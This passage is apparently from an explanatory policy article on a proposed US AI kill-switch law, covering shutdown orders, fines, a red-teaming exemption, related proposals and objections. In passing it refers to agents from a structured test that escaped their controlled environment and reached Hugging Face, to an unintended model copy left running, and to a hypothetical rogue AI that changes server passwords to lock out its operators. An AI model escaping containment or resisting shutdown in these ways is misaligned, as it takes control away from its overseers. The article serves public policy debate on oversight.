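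After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as is practical, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this by audit, remote data or inspection. This is sensible because it doesn't rely on the company's word. A company could confirm an incomplete shutdown in good faith, as the extra version that OpenAI found on 29 July shows.

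A company could petition the department within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last for days before anyone outside the department looked at it.

Fines would reach 2 million dollars a day for most violations and 20 million for disobeying an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about 1.4 million dollars a day from its AI systems, so it could hardly afford to refuse. A company with revenue of 50 billion dollars a year would earn 137 million a day, and might find it cheaper to keep the model running and pay the fine. The government could also take that company to court.

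As introduced, the bill has no rule on protecting the switch. It does not specify how a company should authenticate an order from the department, how many employees must approve a shutdown, or how to keep an intruder from starting one. The department would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, and these could cover security.

### Would the July incident count?

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that this leaves out the incidents that prompted the bill. ExploitGym was certainly a structured test.

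There is a case that the episode was not testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and by 11 July the agents were no longer in one. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of any test. Some of the earlier activity took place in training runs, which may not count as testing. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company that wanted to avoid an order could argue that the whole episode began as a test and remained one.

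The sponsors evidently meant their bill to cover the Hugging Face incident, since Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that the bill "addresses the problems" caused by that incident and the one in June. Congress could settle the question by limiting the exemption to conduct that stays inside the test environment, where researchers could safely provoke bad behaviour without having to report it.

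### Other laws and proposals

The bill was still pending in the House in early September, according to The Indian Express. On 15 September, ten House members, including Lieu, urged their leaders to move quickly on AI legislation. The day before, President Trump had said that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China, MeriTalk reports.

Feldgoise and colleagues still described mandatory AI kill switches as proposals on 12 November. Besides Lieu's bill, they cite a Senate bill (S. 5417), another House bill from Representative Kean, and an executive order from California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Newsom's order, issued on 18 September, aims to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Two years earlier, he vetoed a state bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

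Other federal proposals focus on models before release. *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Henrys) describes a House bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, and a proposal by Senator Mark Warner for the National Security Agency to test them. Legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar goes further and would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites that legislation as a sign of lawmakers' alarm. An audit in May might have found OpenAI's message board, but a test limited to models about to be released would have missed the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release.

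The European Union's AI Act, with its "stop" button for high-risk systems, is already law. Since August 2026, the EU has also been able to order a model withdrawn from its market, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026). The American bill would allow an emergency order to stop a model from running. A model withdrawn from the EU market could still run elsewhere, and neither power could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

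### Objections to a mandatory switch

A government could use the switch against a company or country it disliked, and the June order lends some support to this worry. Small Wars Journal summarises an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it. CyberScoop's piece warns that foreign governments will not want American AI agents that Washington can switch off.

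The sponsors reply that the government already uses such power, and does so "awkwardly". Their bill would at least specify triggers, require a report to Congress and allow a court to review each order. This is a good reply to the claim that the bill creates the danger, since the June shutdown happened without the bill. But it would be more convincing if the bill defined lost control more narrowly and the court could act within days.

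CyberScoop's piece also argues that banks, power grids and water systems will come to depend on AI agents, so a shutdown could cause the kind of disaster it was supposed to prevent. The bill addresses this only partly, because it has the department consider backups and critical infrastructure but does not require users to have a backup. For a model that helps run a power grid, a rehearsed changeover to another system probably matters more than a fast shutdown.

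The third objection is that a switch is a built-in weakness. CyberScoop's piece compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with guaranteed government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because officials would order the company to use the switch rather than operate it remotely themselves. Companies that host their own models can already shut them down, so intruders already have a reason to steal that ability.

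The objection is stronger against the chip licences, and against any attempt to speed up shutdown by routing it through a single command. Having an official telephone each company is slow but hard to hack on a large scale. ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the bill, points out in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that reaching the right people could take hours or days, and wants governments to be able to stop several companies at once. A system that could do that would be very useful in an emergency, but also a very valuable target for attackers.

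Opponents also doubt that the switch would work in an emergency. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Such a lockout would defeat a switch that requires logging in to those servers, but not a circuit breaker with separate wiring, provided that no copy of the AI was running elsewhere.

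Supporters say that a dependable off switch would also help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI, but public support doesn't show that the switch would be safe. Strangers can't reach a car's brakes, and the bill should protect an AI company's switch in the same way by requiring authenticated orders, approval from more than one person for a full shutdown, and regular drills in which somebody tries to trigger or block it.
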